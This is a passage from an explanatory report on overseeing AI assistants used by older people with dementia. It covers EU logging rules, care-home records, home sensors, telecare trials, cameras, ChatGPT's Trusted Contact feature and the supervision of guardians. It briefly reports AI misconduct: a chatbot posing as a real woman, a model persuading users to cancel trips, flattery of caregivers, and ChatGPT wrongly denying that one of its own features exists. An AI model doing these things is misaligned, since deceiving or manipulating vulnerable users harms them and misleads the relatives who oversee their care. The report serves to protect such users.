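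Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu also reproduces, requires providers (roughly, vendors) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of "deployers", organisations or people that use a system under their own authority. A care home that gave residents an assistant could be a deployer. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so in a private house only the vendor would have to keep logs. None of the three articles gives the family a right to read them.

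These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors update assistants often, so whether the duties cover an existing assistant will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

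Annex III includes hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls, but not companionship, reminders or shopping. A general personal assistant may still be high-risk because of how its vendor describes it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system presented as useful for almost everything is high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes the high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

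As a result, a general-purpose assistant could be subject to logging requirements because somebody might use it to rank job applicants, while a companion built for people with dementia might be subject to none. However, the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A narrow companion that judged from Maureen's voice whether she was agitated might still be high-risk, because Annex III covers emotion recognition. The other route covers medical devices and other regulated products, and AI that serves as a safety component in them, but only where the product needs an independent assessment. The European Commission expects many consumer systems, such as smart-home appliances, to fall outside this route, and does not treat purely financial loss as a danger to safety. The July amendments also exclude functions meant solely for convenience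 or user assistance from the definition of a safety function. Maureen lives in England, so she would benefit from these rules only if the vendor sold the same product in the EU and kept the same logs everywhere.

### Electronic visit verification

Home care in the United States has had compulsory logs for several years. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires states to use electronic visit verification for personal care at home paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The same requirement took effect later for home health care. The aim is to stop agencies from billing for visits that nobody made. Each record has six items: the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the place, and the start and end times. Carers usually check in and out with a phone app, a call from the client's landline or a small device in the home.

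Federal guidance does not require satellite tracking, but many of the apps use it. Alexandra Mateescu described the consequences in a 2021 study for the research institute Data & Society, based on interviews with carers and clients. When an app failed to register a visit, carers could be paid late or not at all, and they spent unpaid time correcting errors. Clients disliked having their movements recorded as a condition of getting help. Some systems flagged visits that began or ended away from the registered address, which is a nuisance for disabled people whose carers are there partly to help them go out.

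The evidence that these records help is weak. They can expose a carer who claims for a visit when their phone was across town, but convincing studies comparing fraud before and after the records were introduced are hard to find. Counting rejected claims would not show how much fraud there was, because a claim may also be rejected when the carer's phone battery was flat.

There is even less evidence on quality, and the six items could hardly provide it. A carer can spend two hours on the sofa looking at her phone and still have a perfect record, but taking the client to see the client's sister may be recorded as an error. A log of an assistant's actions has the same weakness. It might show that Maureen talks to the assistant for three hours every afternoon, but only someone who knows her could tell whether those conversations are a comfort or the reason she no longer rings Pat.

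### Records that nursing homes write about themselves

Visit verification at least takes its times from a clock, whereas American nursing homes write their own assessments of residents. The government uses those assessments to publish each home's rate of serious falls on a website called Care Compare. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), checked the assessments against records that the homes do not control.

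The investigators used hospital bills sent to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to identify nursing-home residents who had gone to hospital after a fall with a major injury. They then looked for each fall in the home's own assessments and found that homes had failed to report 43% of them. *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025), from the advocacy group LTCCC, adds that nearly 18,400 of more than 42,000 falls between July 2022 and June 2023 were missing, and that the share missing ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. For-profit homes, chains and larger homes failed to report most often.

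The homes with the lowest published fall rates were also the least likely to have reported the falls in the study. HHS OIG concludes that their low rates probably reflect missing reports rather than safer care. A family that chose a home for its low fall rate may have chosen one that often failed to report falls. The study covers only falls that led to hospital, and the reports could be missing for any reason from deliberate concealment to a forgotten form. But even a home that forgets gets a better score, so it has little reason to improve its reporting.

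The problem is long-standing and extends beyond nursing homes. HHS OIG (2026) cites a 2023 investigation of home health agencies, which had failed to report 55% of such falls accurately. Sanghavi (2023) used the same kind of comparison to study how falls and pressure ulcers were reported between 2011 and 2017. In an earlier study of data from 2011 to 2015, Sanghavi found that nursing homes had reported only 57.5% of major-injury falls, so the unreported share seems to have barely changed in a decade.

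A vendor's log is also a record that an organisation writes about itself. The hospital bills helped with the falls because somebody else had written them for another purpose. A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody altered the assessments afterwards. For Maureen, the equivalents of the hospital bills are her bank statement, the supermarket's order history and the pharmacist's refill dates. If the bank statement shows eleven payments and the log shows nine, Colin should ask the vendor about the other two. Conversation is much harder to check this way, because a chatbot's claim to be a real woman leaves no trace in anybody else's records until the user acts on it, and he may already be on his way to the station by then.

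Independent records help only if somebody reads them. The federal agency that runs Medicare also runs Care Compare, so it already had both the hospital bills and the assessments that contradicted them. It has agreed to HHS OIG's recommendations to make the fall data more complete and accurate and to look at whether the same approach could improve its other quality measures. HHS OIG still lists both recommendations as unimplemented and expects the next update in January 2027.

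## Watching the person and the home from a distance

Suppose Maureen's assistant reminds her about lunch and she answers that she has eaten. The log accurately records both, but she may have had nothing since breakfast. If a sensor showed that the fridge door had stayed shut, Colin would have a reason to ask, much as the hospital bills gave investigators a reason to doubt the nursing homes' fall records. Sensors can also detect a fall in the hallway or the front door opening at three in the morning. An assistant that only talks to Maureen will log these events only if she mentions them.

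### From sensor to responder

Each home sensor records very little. *Experiences with home monitoring technology in older adults with traumatic brain injury* (2024) describes a typical set: infrared sensors that detect movement up to nine metres away, door sensors, smart plugs that record when someone uses an appliance, and a mat under the mattress that measures heart rate, breathing and movement. A base unit sends the readings to a server.

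Software then looks for anything unusual. Some rules are the same for everyone, such as an alert when the front door opens at night, while others depend on the person's habits. *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* (Lu, Silvera-Tawil and colleagues, 2025) tested an Australian system that spent 21 days learning how each person usually moved about, washed, dressed and prepared meals. If the software rated a person's activity as unexpected for two days in a row, the care provider phoned them or emailed their case manager. A two-day wait suits a gradual loss of appetite but is too long to be of use after a fall.

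Someone has to act on the alert. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues, 2025) compares three English councils under invented names. In Riverbourne, a monitoring team reviewed the data and phoned the family. In Eastvale, the supplier handled urgent alerts such as falls, while relatives watched for slower changes. One staff member there feared that relatives would take this on and be exhausted within about a month.

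In *Using a Proactive Telecare System to Support Independence, Health, and Well-Being*, Fothergill, Latham and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler system with 30 older people for eight weeks. The pilot was too small to show whether the system improved their health. Users pressed an "OK" button once a day. If someone missed the agreed time, staff phoned them, then a relative or friend, and called the emergency services if they could not reach anyone and feared a critical risk. This could work well for a person who knows when they are not OK, but Maureen might press the button cheerfully on a day when she had missed lunch and her tablets.

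Even a good alert needs interpretation. One man told Wherton and colleagues that he had noticed his mother's front door was open for three or four minutes. When he rang her, she said she had wanted to see who was passing. "She is lonely, that's the problem," he said. Another relative described her mother going out one afternoon. This would have looked normal to a monitoring centre, but it was an emergency for this woman.

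Staff and families also used the sensors to check on paid carers. One care provider asked for more hours, saying a client regularly stayed up until two in the morning, but the sensors showed the client in bed at eleven. A relative who could see how briefly carers stayed in the kitchen complained to the carers' head office about dirty dishes. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how often such checks were right.

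The sensors can mislead too. One family was distressed because they felt social care staff gave the data more weight than a practitioner's concerns about their grandmother's wandering. Sensors also fall off walls and run out of battery, and some users unplug the hub. If a system cannot tell a dead battery from a period of little activity, it may falsely reassure the family.

### What the trials measured

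The best evidence on people with dementia comes from the ATTILA trial, reported in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021). The trial randomly assigned 495 people in 11 English local authority areas to one of two packages. The full package, for 248 people, included all the devices an assessor thought suitable and a service to respond to alerts. The basic package, for the other 247, was limited to smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm. The trial mainly tested whether the full package kept people out of care homes for longer and whether it was worth its cost.

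The full package made no clear difference to either. People who had it entered care at 0.84 times the rate of the others, after adjusting for their being, by chance, less impaired at the start. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.12, so the equipment may have delayed many moves into care or slightly hastened them. Assessors often recommended devices that did not match people's needs, so better-chosen equipment might have shown a benefit.

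Some of the smaller results are more interesting for oversight. Safety concerns led to 12 moves into care among people with the full package and four among the others. Howard and colleagues suggest that the equipment may have made families more aware of hazards, but with so few moves the difference could easily be chance. People with the full package also rated their own quality of life lower, by the equivalent of about 38 days of full health over two years. Relatives' ratings showed no such difference. Many participants' ratings were missing, so the loss may not be real, but if it was, the relatives did not notice it.

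*Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reports on a larger trial, the Whole Systems Demonstrator, with 2,600 people from 217 general practices in Cornwall, Kent and Newham. Researchers randomly assigned whole practices to telecare or usual care. Devices such as bed sensors, fall detectors and medication dispensers sent data by telephone line to a centre that watched for alerts around the clock. Over 12 months, 46.8% of the telecare group went into hospital, compared with 49.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In the telecare group, 3.1% moved permanently into care, compared with 3.2% of the others. So few people moved that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction, and it did not specifically recruit people with dementia.

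More recent trials have mostly addressed other questions. Lu and colleagues randomised 195 older Australians and analysed results from 130. Monitoring slightly improved a measure of quality of life related to social care after six months, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after 12 months, when the pandemic may have interfered. The trial excluded people whose cognitive impairment prevented them from consenting. *Evaluating In-Home Assistive Technology for Dementia Caregivers* (Chen, Scheffer and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials that recruited 284 carers in all and tested sensors that warned them about falls and wandering. The system reduced carers' anxiety in one trial and protected their sleep in both. Three of the paper's eight authors work for the company that supplied the system.

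*Assessment of an automated telesurveillance system on the incidence of serious falls* (Sawadogo, Nys and colleagues, 2025) reports on a French trial with 213 residents of three nursing homes, about half of whom had an automated camera in their room at night. The camera alerted staff when it detected a fall, and a geriatrician could later review the images, with a committee's permission, to work out how to prevent another. Residents with cameras had an average of 0.24 serious falls a year, compared with 0.49 for the rest.

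That result probably overstates the benefit of the cameras. The averages divide falls by the number of residents originally assigned to each group, but 31 of the 104 residents with cameras dropped out of the study, mostly because they died, compared with 18 of the other 109. Residents who left early had less time to have a fall recorded, which biases the comparison in favour of the cameras. Staff also knew who had a camera, and Sawadogo and colleagues think staff may have looked harder for falls among residents without one.

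None of these trials counted mistreatment. The French cameras could hardly have caught any by staff, because they switched off when a member of staff entered the room and signalled their presence. Moves into a care home are a poor substitute measure, since successful monitoring could make them more or less likely. A daughter who discovers that her father's carers leave after ten minutes might find a better agency and keep him at home, or she might lose confidence in home care. The trials give good reason to doubt that a standard telecare package keeps people at home for longer, but they don't show whether monitoring exposes bad care. To find out, researchers would need an independent count of mistreatment and probably a much larger trial, because proven cases are rare.

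### Cameras in residents' rooms

Families who suspect mistreatment often want a camera. By February 2025, 19 American states had laws allowing cameras in nursing-home rooms, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Electronic Monitoring Devices in Long-term Care Facilities* (2025). Texas passed the first in 2001. The resident usually decides, or a representative does if the resident cannot. For example, the Virginia Administrative Code's *Electronic monitoring in resident rooms* requires a signed request and a consent form kept in the resident's medical record. The Code of Virginia also prohibits homes from letting staff refuse to enter a room just because it has a camera.

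Elsewhere the home may decide whether to allow cameras. Axios' *Capitol roundup* (2026) reports that the Arizona House approved a right to cameras in April 2026, one day after the arrest of a care worker accused of sexually assaulting a resident with dementia, but no such right became law that session. Hoodline's *Nursing home cameras snubbed again at Arizona Capitol* (2026) explains that each home still sets its own policy. The Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1564*, which the governor signed, only requires homes to disclose electronic monitoring to the state health department.

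Roommates are a serious obstacle to using cameras, since 84% of nursing-home beds in Florida are in shared rooms. Under a bill that Florida legislators considered in 2025, which takes the usual approach, the roommate would have to consent and could set conditions, such as pointing the camera away from their bed. If they refused, the home would have to try to move one of the two residents. A roommate with dementia may, like the person who wants the camera, be unable to consent, in which case a second representative has to decide. The same procedure would make sense for an assistant with a microphone, which can pick up both residents.

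England has no equivalent statute. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects care homes there, has published guidance for care providers and for families considering a camera. The Commission leaves the choice to them but expects them to think about less intrusive options and about consent. If a resident cannot make this decision, the usual best-interests rule applies. Data-protection law covers a home that records its residents.

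Cameras can detect abuse. The Florida analysis describes an Oklahoma City case in which a camera filmed nursing-home employees stuffing latex gloves into a 96-year-old resident's mouth, taunting her and throwing her on the bed. Her family won $1.2 million. In Michigan, a son hid a camera in an alarm clock and, according to the family's lawsuit, recorded carers abusing his father and using ethnic slurs.

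These cases are weak evidence of how often cameras work. Cameras that film only ordinary care, or miss a slap because they face the wrong way, don't make the news. The cases are also weak evidence of deterrence, because the staff did not know about the hidden cameras. A visible camera might deter abuse, or might move it out of view, such as to the bathroom. Finding out would require comparing similar rooms with and without cameras, using a measure of abuse other than the footage.

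Opinions among staff are mixed. *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'* (2019) describes interviews in dementia care homes that did not use video. A resident's daughter thought that cameras would "keep everyone on their toes", and a care worker said that people with good practice had nothing to hide. The managers of another home objected, mainly because of residents' privacy. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (2024) reports that some staff in mental-health wards valued video as evidence against false allegations, and that staff found a bedroom camera disturbed patients' sleep less than someone coming in to check.

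Much less is known about what residents with dementia think. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* (2026) mentions a survey in which patients and families found video less intrusive than an observer in the room, but that was in hospitals, where the observer would be a stranger. Wherton and colleagues interviewed 16 relatives but only three people who lived with the sensors, mostly because the others lacked capacity to consent to an interview.

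### When the person forgets the camera

The main objection to monitoring people at home is that they undress, argue, cry and talk to themselves there, and normally choose who sees it. Steven Blum monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with a listening device that picks up coughs, toilet flushes and bits of private conversation (Rowlands, 2026, summarizing Blum's article *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*). Defenders of monitoring reply that an unexplained bruise or a night on the bathroom floor is worse than some loss of privacy.

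The objection still applies when someone has forgotten the camera, even though it can't embarrass them while they don't know it is there. Most people would think a hotel had wronged a guest by filming her in the shower, even if she never found out. In Wherton and colleagues' study, a relative had put cameras in a woman's home and told her about them, but doubted that she understood what they could show and thought she "would be mortified if she knew". Forgetting also takes away a practical defence, because someone who remembers the camera can close a door or get dressed before walking past it.

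It also strengthens the reply. A resident who cannot remember being slapped cannot report it, and if the only witness is the person who slapped her, a recording may be the only evidence.

Memory loss strengthens both arguments, so the decision has to depend on the particular harm and device. If a resident has unexplained bruises on her arms, a bedroom camera used for a few weeks could show the cause when few other things could. If the worry is that Maureen misses lunch, a fridge sensor gives Colin most of the information he needs without showing him his mother in her nightdress. A camera would show more, but somebody would have to watch it. Relatives in *Exploring the Needs and Requirements of Informal Caregivers of Older Adults* (2023) found constant checking exhausting and opposed cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms.

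One signature at installation is also not enough for a person who will forget it. *Ethical considerations in design and implementation of home-based smart care for dementia* (Hine, Nilforooshan and Barnaghi, 2022) points out that reminders keep consent current, but too many make people feel constantly watched. A small sign by the device and a conversation every month or so might be a fair compromise. The explanation should be simple but true. One family told a woman with dementia that her sensors were "alarms for the property", which probably spared her some confusion but also gave her no chance to object to what the sensors really did.

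### Checking the assistant against the user's life

Home sensors can test an assistant's account the same way they tested the care provider's story about late nights. Here are some invented examples from Maureen's house.

| Assistant's log | Independent record | Another explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Lunch reminder at 12:30; Maureen said she had eaten | Fridge and kettle unused since 08:50 | Pat took her out for lunch |
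| Evening tablet confirmed at 19:05 | Pill dispenser still closed at 22:00 | She took one from an old packet |
| Call to Colin after a fall, marked "connected" | No call on Colin's phone | The assistant rang his old number |
| "Quiet night", no requests | Front door open from 02:40 to 02:55 | The door sensor is faulty |

A mismatch does not prove that the assistant is at fault, since Maureen may have skipped lunch because of toothache. But the log has thousands of entries, and the mismatch shows Colin which few minutes to check. Even innocent explanations can be useful, since an assistant that rings an old number in an emergency has a dangerous fault.

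The check works only if the second record is separate from the assistant. Many assistants can control household devices, so a vendor might offer to have the assistant read the fridge sensor and include the result in Colin's weekly summary. One fault could then corrupt both the assistant's account and the record meant to check it. The sensor should report directly to Colin or a monitoring service.

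Detecting slower harms requires comparing a person's habits over time. If Maureen went out four afternoons a week before she had the assistant and now goes out once, the assistant may be displacing the people in her life. Bad weather or the progress of her dementia could also explain the change, so somebody would still have to ask her and her friends. The sensors should be installed a few weeks before the assistant. Otherwise the software will learn her habits after the assistant has begun to change them, and treat the one weekly outing as normal.

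Home sensors, like bank statements, miss most of what happens in conversation. A door sensor cannot detect an assistant flattering Maureen or telling a stranger her bank balance.

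## What family members and legal representatives can check

Because they know the user, relatives and old friends may notice changes that sensors and other reviewers would miss, for example that she has stopped ringing her sister or started repeating the assistant's opinions about her neighbours. But most of them have no training in judging an assistant, and a few want the user's money.

### What relatives know, and what they miss

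Suppose the assistant orders twelve tins of golden syrup in November and the duplicate check flags the order. Colin knows that his mother makes puddings for the church sale every year, so he can dismiss the alert in seconds. He also knows that Derek, whom she keeps writing to, mends her gutters. A stranger reading the same log would have to investigate both the order and Derek.

Relatives who see someone often can miss slow changes, though. For *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) visited older Americans who reported memory problems and found people skipping meals and living in homes so cluttered that only narrow paths remained. None of the friends and relatives who helped them mentioned these problems. The researchers suspect that some were being tactful and that others saw the person too often to notice the decline. Colin would do better to compare this month's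 summary with one from last year than with last week's.

Colin cannot detect some faults, however well he knows Maureen. If the assistant tells her that a painkiller is safe with her blood thinner, he can see that it has given medical advice, but he needs a pharmacist to check whether the advice is right. Persuasion can be just as hard to recognise. When the model in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment talked users out of trips, any one conversation might have looked like sensible concern about a tiring journey. Colin also lives two hours away and would like to read that his mother is thriving, so he is open to flattery, like the ordinary adults in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

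He cannot see what the vendor does with her voice recordings once they leave the house. Because he sees only one assistant, a fault that affects thousands of homes may look to him like a one-off mistake.

### Trusted Contact and parental controls

OpenAI has built a role for a friend or relative into ChatGPT, but only for one kind of danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature on 7 May 2026. It works in five steps:

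1. An adult user names one other adult in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can choose somebody else.
3. Software scans the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk of self-harm. If it finds them, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways of starting a conversation with that person.
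4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short notice with the general reason and a suggestion to check in. It contains no quotations or transcript.

According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, staff review a conversation only if the user has first received the warning. The page also describes the trigger more narrowly, as talk of suicide.

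Much of this is worth copying. The user picks the contact, who has to agree, and a person screens out some false alarms before anyone alerts the family. But the feature would not have helped Wongbandue, who wanted to meet a woman, not to harm himself. Maureen's cat food, missed tablets and new online friend would not trigger it either. The user also has to know the feature exists and set it up in advance.

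In *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), published in September by the American public broadcaster NPR, the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee writes that ChatGPT had never mentioned Trusted Contact to her, her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT then opened an account, and the set-up process did not mention the feature either. When asked about it aloud, ChatGPT replied that she might be thinking of another app, and it corrected itself only when Chatterjee insisted. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the feature does not work in voice mode yet, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The spokesperson described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

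The test covered only one new account. Still, a person with dementia is more likely than most to use voice and less likely to explore a settings menu or argue with a wrong answer. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally every user would get the offer before any emergency. Users like Maureen should get it even earlier, while they can still choose the person.

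Parents of teenagers get much more power. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes the current version.

| | Trusted Contact | Parental controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | One adult, chosen by the user | One parent or guardian, linked by mutual agreement |
| Settings they control | None | Quiet hours, voice, saved memories, image generation and others |
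| What triggers an alert | Possible suicide risk | Serious self-harm concerns, signs of disordered eating, or an account closed over violence |
| Access to conversations | None | None |
| Who can end it | Either person | Either person; the parent is told if the teenager does it |

Colin might well want quiet hours after six in the evening. But the parental controls end when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older, and the instructions make no exception for a young man with a severe learning disability whose parents are now his legal guardians. He then moves from the right-hand column to the left, where he can use the options only if he can work the settings himself.

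Just extending parental controls to adults would leave out what Colin most needs to see. Neither feature lets the overseer set a spending limit or get an alert when the user writes to a stranger.

### Whom the assistant should serve

Maureen takes her assistant, which runs on her phone, to a doctor's appointment. Later Colin asks it what the doctor said. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed people a storyboard much like this, one of 25 in which an older person's interests conflicted with a caregiver's. They interviewed 38 people, made up of 18 healthy older adults, 10 people in early cognitive decline, and the 10 caregivers of those in decline. They used the term "affiliation" to mean whom an assistant works for.

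*Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024) reports that participants thought the assistant should work for the older person at first, then increasingly for the caregivers as the person declined. Healthy people wanted it to make decisions the way they would themselves. Those already in decline preferred it to decide the way their caregivers would, partly because they worried about being a burden.

It is dangerous to build an assistant whose loyalty changes gradually, even if such a change is reasonable to expect. If the vendor's software deferred to Colin a little more each month, Maureen would lose decisions without anyone having assessed whether she could still make them, and she might go on confiding in the assistant as if it were still hers. Any change in what the assistant tells to whom should be recorded, and somebody should explain it to her.

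*Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) found sharper disagreements in interviews that used storyboards. The participants were 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each made up of a person with memory problems and their main family caregiver. The healthy older adults wanted an assistant that stayed in the background and followed instructions. Caregivers wanted to control it because they felt responsible for whatever happened. The people with memory problems wanted it to speak up for them to relatives and professionals once they could no longer do so themselves, and one 70-year-old woman thought her legal papers should include it.

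They were less sure what the assistant should pass on. A 69-year-old man said his children would need to know if he often overspent, while a 71-year-old woman feared that it could "rat you out" when her children asked about her driving. Caregivers were happy for it to keep secrets from outsiders but expected to be told themselves.

One healthy participant described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was afraid to look for a new lawyer in case her son stopped loving her. Most participants thought an assistant could take the friend's side more safely than a person, since nobody would suspect software of wanting the money. But the vendor has its own interests, and an assistant known for being neutral would be in a good position to serve them.

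Participants were reacting to imaginary assistants, and only one had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. The people with memory problems also reviewed the storyboards with their caregivers. Someone who is afraid of her husband will not usually say so while he is sitting next to her, so the study probably understates the conflict.

To learn what families already do, Lee and colleagues interviewed ten older people and one helper for each, three times over about three weeks. Five of the helpers were friends or neighbours, and only one was an adult child. Many of the older people told each helper just enough for the task and hid from their children how much help they needed. An 86-year-old woman who used a power wheelchair left her front door unlocked so that a neighbour could come in and help her dress, and she hid this from her son.

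A weekly summary with the line "front door unlocked overnight, neighbour arrived 07:30" would reveal her secret to her son, but it would also alert him to a real danger. An assistant that sends everything to the next of kin by default will keep making this choice for the user, usually against her wishes. It would be better to ask her what each person may know. The neighbour might be the better reviewer for daily matters, with the son hearing only about emergencies.

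None of the ten participants had a dementia diagnosis, and the researchers deliberately did not ask them to imagine an assistant, so we don't know how much of this secrecy they would give up for a safer assistant.

### The work of checking

Reviewing an assistant adds work for people who already have too much to do. A 64-year-old woman caring for her husband told Chang, Reig and colleagues that alerts about his driving would "just stress me", though she also did not want him to hurt anyone.

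*Remindful* (Lai and Mihailidis, 2026) gives some idea of how much caregivers may have to check. The study put tablets that displayed reminders in the homes of two people with dementia and gave the caregivers daily reports. In the first home, people acknowledged 120 of 144 reminders over four weeks. In the second, they acknowledged 252 of 979 over eight weeks, which left about 13 a day unacknowledged.

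Most of those 13 probably meant very little. Both men found touchscreens difficult. The man in the second home sometimes did the task after the reminder had expired, or was out at an appointment. Sometimes the reminder asked about a task he believed he had already done, and he became upset: "I'm telling you I did it and you said I didn't do it." His wife, who lived with him, could usually work out what had happened, and she found the reminders useful mainly as prompts for herself. A daughter in another city who saw only the acknowledgement rate might conclude that he was declining fast.

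Two homes are too few to show how common such misreadings are, but the ten caregivers the researchers interviewed beforehand wanted summaries rather than raw data.

Software might take over part of the checking. In *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI* (Lai, Black and colleagues, 2025), the language model GPT-4 wrote follow-up questions for 64 real reminders and flagged worrying answers for a caregiver. Two advisers who had cared for relatives with dementia suggested asking about things the person can see, such as "How many pills are left in your morning pillbox?", so that the answer doesn't depend on memory. Any reminder could benefit from such questions. The reported accuracy of the flags is less useful, because GPT-4 wrote the answers it judged and the researchers left out reminders about medication.

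Willing relatives don't always stay available, either. A relative named as a reviewer may have moved abroad two years later. *Turnover in Care Networks of Older Adults*, an analysis of American survey data from 2011 to 2019, found that more than half of older people receiving care had a caregiver join or leave within a year.

### When the relative is the exploiter

So far Colin has been honest. AARP (2023), the American organisation for older people, estimates that people over 60 in the United States lose $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation. It attributes 72% of that, or $20.3 billion, to people the victim knows, such as relatives, friends and caregivers. The totals include an allowance for unreported cases and depend heavily on it.

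Other sources give quite different shares. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied financial firms' reports of suspicious activity and found strangers responsible in 51% of cases, according to AARP's account of the bureau's 2019 report. Fox Business' *The surprising source behind financial elder abuse, according to researchers* reports that callers to a national elder-abuse helpline named family members 47% of the time. Israel's welfare ministry put the family's share at 92% in 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post.

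Much of the disagreement probably arises because each body sees different cases. A bank is good at spotting a sudden transfer to an unknown account overseas, but it has little reason to query a son who withdraws £200 every Friday with his mother's card. Helplines and welfare ministries hear from families. The bank reports also count cases, whereas AARP's 72% is a share of the money. These figures don't measure how likely any particular relative is to steal, and most relatives presumably don't steal. Still, given these figures, it would be unwise to design oversight as though the threat always came from outside the family.

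Underreporting makes the problem worse. AARP estimates that 87.5% of people exploited by someone they know never report it to the authorities, compared with about a third of those exploited by strangers. Officials who investigate abuse told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that victims are reluctant to implicate relatives and caregivers. A victim may depend on the thief to do her shopping, or may not have noticed the theft.

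An assistant gives a dishonest relative new ways to steal. With the password, Colin could raise the spending limit and switch off the alerts. He could also say "Mum wants you to send me £300" in her kitchen and leave a log entry that looks like her request. Relatives can misuse ordinary protections too. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Elder Financial Exploitation Trusted Others* (2026) advises people to name somebody they trust in a power of attorney, but to be careful about adding relatives to bank accounts, since this may give them a legal right to the money. To watch for odd payments, Colin only needs permission to view the account.

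The spending alone does not prove theft. Research described in MIT AgeLab's *Taylor Brennan Leads Roundtable on Dementia and Finance at ASA 2026* (2026) found that people with dementia begin losing money several years before diagnosis, mainly because their own financial decisions get worse. Large gifts to a niece could be exploitation, confusion or generosity. In one of the storyboards by Chang, Reig and colleagues, the assistant mentions such gifts to the older woman herself. That is a respectful first step for somebody who can weigh the information, but Maureen might soon forget it or repeat it to the niece, so a second person has to hear about the gifts too.

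### How guardians, deputies and payees are supervised

Courts have dealt with untrustworthy representatives for centuries, mostly by making them keep accounts. In England and Wales, a deputy normally sends a yearly report of decisions made and money spent to the Public Guardian, an official who supervises deputies. Deputies who handle money usually also have to buy a security bond, a form of insurance that repays the person they represent if they misuse the funds. The Public Guardian can send a visitor to see the deputy and the person represented, and can ask the Court of Protection to remove the deputy.

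Colin is an attorney, and attorneys, unlike deputies, file no routine accounts. The Public Guardian investigates an attorney when somebody raises a concern. The law relies on the fact that Maureen chose Colin while she still could, which is a fair reason to trust him at first but offers little protection years later. She could have protected herself better by requiring him, in the power of attorney, to show Pat the accounts each year.

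American guardians answer to state courts, which generally require an inventory of the person's property, then regular financial accounts and reports on the person's welfare. Some courts read these filings much more closely than others. In a 2006 AARP survey of people involved in guardianship monitoring, more than 40% said their court had nobody assigned to visit people under guardianship. More recent national figures are scarce.

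In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 20 closed cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In 12 of the cases, the court had failed to oversee the guardian after the appointment. GAO investigators also applied for certification as guardians in four states under invented identities. All four states certified them, although one identity had bad credit and another used a dead person's Social Security number. GAO chose the 20 cases because they had gone wrong, so they do not show how common abuse is. In 2016 it concluded that the extent of abuse by guardians was unknown, largely because courts did not collect the data.

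Benefit payees get even lighter supervision. The US Social Security Administration appoints a "representative payee" to receive benefits for somebody who cannot manage them. Many payees send in a yearly form accounting for the money, and some, mainly organisations, also receive on-site reviews. Since 2018 the law has excused spouses, and parents who live with the beneficiary, from the form. In 2007 a National Research Council committee concluded that the form was a poor way to detect misuse. A payee who has spent the money on himself can report that it went on the beneficiary's food and housing.

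The person under supervision writes the account, as with the nursing homes' fall records. Bank statements and unannounced visits help because the representative doesn't control them, but somebody has to pay for the hours they take. The assistant's log could be another check. It would show each purchase, the delivery address and every change to the spending limit, which is more than most courts learn about a guardian's conduct. The log can serve as a check only if the representative cannot edit it and somebody else reads it.

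### Rules for a family

Every user should have at least two reviewers with different interests. Two brothers who will split the estate count as one reviewer, because both gain if their mother spends less on carers. Pat inherits nothing and sees Maureen every week, so she is a good second reviewer alongside Colin. Each should automatically hear about any setting the other changes and anything that benefits the other, such as a payment to Colin or a delivery to his house. Neither should be able to remove the other. Each also needs a named substitute, because carers change often.

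Reviewers should start with alerts and open transcripts only when an alert gives them a reason. An alert such as "Three payments to a new person this week, £140 in total" is enough for Colin to ring his mother. If her answer worries him, he can look at the payment entries. Her messages should come last, and stay locked unless someone other than the two of them agrees to open them. This protects her privacy and saves him time. If the alerts take more than about ten minutes a week, he will probably start ignoring them, so it would be safer to drop the trivial ones than to hope he reads them all.

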